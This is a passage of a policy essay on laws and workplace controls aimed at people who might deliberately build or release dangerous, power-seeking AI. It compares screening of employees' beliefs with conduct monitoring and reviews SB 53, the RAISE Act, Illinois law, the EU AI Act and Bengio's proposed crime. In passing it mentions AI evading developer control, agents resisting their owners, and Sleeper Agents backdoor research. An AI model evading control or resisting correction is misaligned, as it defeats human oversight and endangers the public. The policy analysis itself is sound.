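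Screening employees has some merit. A bank wouldn't let someone who thought theft was admirable guard the vault, and an employer would be reckless to ignore an engineer who says she would release any model she judged worthy. She is describing something she might do, which is different from merely holding the ethical opinion that conscious AIs could matter more than people.

People have a right to believe that AI should replace humans, and in the United States the First Amendment limits how far the government can punish them for it. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, though a court might not count a moral philosophy as politics. A company has more freedom than a government to choose its staff, but if a few companies provide most of the jobs in a field, a shared list of unacceptable beliefs could end a person's career.

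Beliefs are also poor predictors of behaviour. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 5 percent accept human extinction and one would release a dangerous model. Even a perfect test of belief would identify 250 people, at least 249 of whom would never release one. It would miss the dangerous employee if he didn't hold the belief but wanted money, was being blackmailed, or had fallen in love with an AI. A real test would be much worse, because anyone who planned to release a model would lie.

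The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, had been a communist in Germany. British officials had reports of this and cleared him anyway, so taking his beliefs more seriously might have stopped him. But in 1954 the American government revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. It annulled that decision in 2022, long after his death, because the process had been unfair.

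Oppenheimer's case shows how easily officials can use a loyalty test against someone whose advice they dislike. An AI company could do the same to employees who criticise its safety record. "Utilitarian" would be an especially convenient label, because many people who work on AI safety are sympathetic to utilitarianism. If the head of a company wanted AI to replace humanity, he would also be in charge of the screening.

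Controls on conduct avoid most of these problems because the company doesn't have to find out who is a utilitarian, a spy or merely careless. It can also investigate suspicious behavior, such as downloads at strange hours or attempts to switch off a security log. Vetting is still useful for the most sensitive jobs, but it should focus on threats, past misconduct and hidden financial ties.

### What the laws say about intent

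California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, with nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

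This definition doesn't depend on what the developer wanted. It covers a company that means to cause a disaster as well as a careless one, since anyone who plans a disaster can foresee it. The part about evading control fits a deliberate builder badly, because if a developer sets an AI free on purpose, a lawyer could argue that it hasn't evaded anyone. The part about serious crimes would still apply if the AI killed people by itself.

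| Law | Who faces the main duties | Does the developer's intent matter? | Highest fine for the main violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Only for misleading statements, where good faith is a defence | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
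| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Fines require intention or negligence | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws mainly require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. The plan must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties," including its own staff. But a developer who wanted a harmful system could write a weak plan and follow it. If he lied about it instead, a $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 percent of his company's yearly revenue.

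New York's law was originally stronger. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. Its reference to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence concerned what the AI did, judged as if a human had done it, not the developer's state of mind.

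Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The replacement text (New York State Senate, 2026) drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and changes what companies must report. Under the original law, the theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the new text, as under California's law, theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. If an engineer copied a dangerous model's weights, neither law would clearly require the company to tell the state until someone was killed or injured as a result.

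Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to examine the company's internal controls as well as its paperwork, so the auditor might notice if one person could release a model alone. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

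California and Illinois also protect employees with safety duties who report a catastrophic danger. Large companies must give these employees an anonymous way to report, and do not have to share a complaint with an executive accused in it. These protections may be the most useful provisions against a deliberate builder at the top of a company, because he would need help from people who knew what he was doing.

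The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers who publish safety documents from liability for critical harms unless the developers caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly." Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose that the law presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its AI to do great harm. Careless developers would face a greater risk of liability under their rule. A deliberate builder would be liable under either, but the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter someone who expects civilisation to end.

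The European Union's AI Act allows fines when a company breaks its rules "intentionally or negligently," so it covers both deliberate and careless developers. Regulators can also order a model off the market. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can count toward putting it in the "systemic risk" category. Releasing such a model's weights doesn't remove the safety duties, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes that category, as Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

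Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice. The chairs of its safety chapter describe the code as voluntary in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. Companies that follow it must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers insider risks. But the Act mainly covers products for the European market, and someone building a hostile AI in secret would be unlikely to comply with it.

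The most important gap in all four laws is that they hardly apply to someone who retrains a downloaded model. California's threshold is based on the computing power a developer has used or intends to use, and five hours of retraining on one chip is far below it. The state's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might someday pose catastrophic risks and that this could require another law.

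### Ordinary crimes and Bengio's proposal

Ordinary criminal law covers much of what a deliberate builder might do. Killing people with an AI is murder, and planning it with someone else is conspiracy. If an agent breaks into other people's computers on its owner's instructions, the owner has committed a computer crime. An engineer who takes a model from her employer could go to prison for stealing trade secrets, even if she meant well.

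It is much less clear what crime a person commits by building a power-seeking AI on his own computer before it has hurt anyone. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill, and someone who hopes to free a benevolent AI doesn't have one. Reckless endangerment, a crime in New York and many other states, doesn't require that intent, but prosecutors would have to prove that he knowingly created a substantial risk of serious injury. That would be difficult because experts disagree about whether such an AI could ever escape control.

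Yoshua Bengio has suggested a law that would fill this gap. It would make it a crime to create, or "work towards" creating, an AI that has interests of its own "by design" and is powerful enough to defeat humanity. He compared this to the way many governments criminalize human cloning. He made the suggestion in a 2023 interview with Garrison Lovely, published in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, where he also said that the views of Larry Page and Richard Sutton gave him "the creeps."

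The words "by design" limit the law to deliberate builders. It would cover even those who didn't want anyone to die, such as an engineer who released a self-interested AI out of kindness. Sutton could keep arguing for succession, because the law would punish only work on such a system. ChaosGPT's maker would probably be innocent, since his program couldn't have overpowered anyone.

It could be difficult to prove that a company designed an AI to seek power. The company might say that it had trained an agent to protect itself from hackers, and the same training could help the agent resist its owners. Prosecutors would need instructions, training data or messages that showed what the company intended. The law would also need an exception for safety research, because *Sleeper Agents* deliberately trained harmful behaviour into models in order to study it. Without a careful definition, "work towards"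 could cover much of the research on AI agents, or too little for anyone to be charged.

A criminal law against building power-seeking AI wouldn't deter someone who wanted to die along with everyone else. It could still make investors, employees and cloud companies unwilling to help him, and it would let the police step in before he released the AI. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours complained about the smell from its anthrax, and the authorities did very little. A similar warning about a power-seeking AI would be more useful if building one were already illegal.

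Bengio recognised that a national law wouldn't bind other countries. He suggested that countries with common safety standards should trade freely with one another and put up trade barriers, particularly on AI products, against those that refused to join. He also wanted a "Plan B" in case a hostile government built a dangerous AI anyway.
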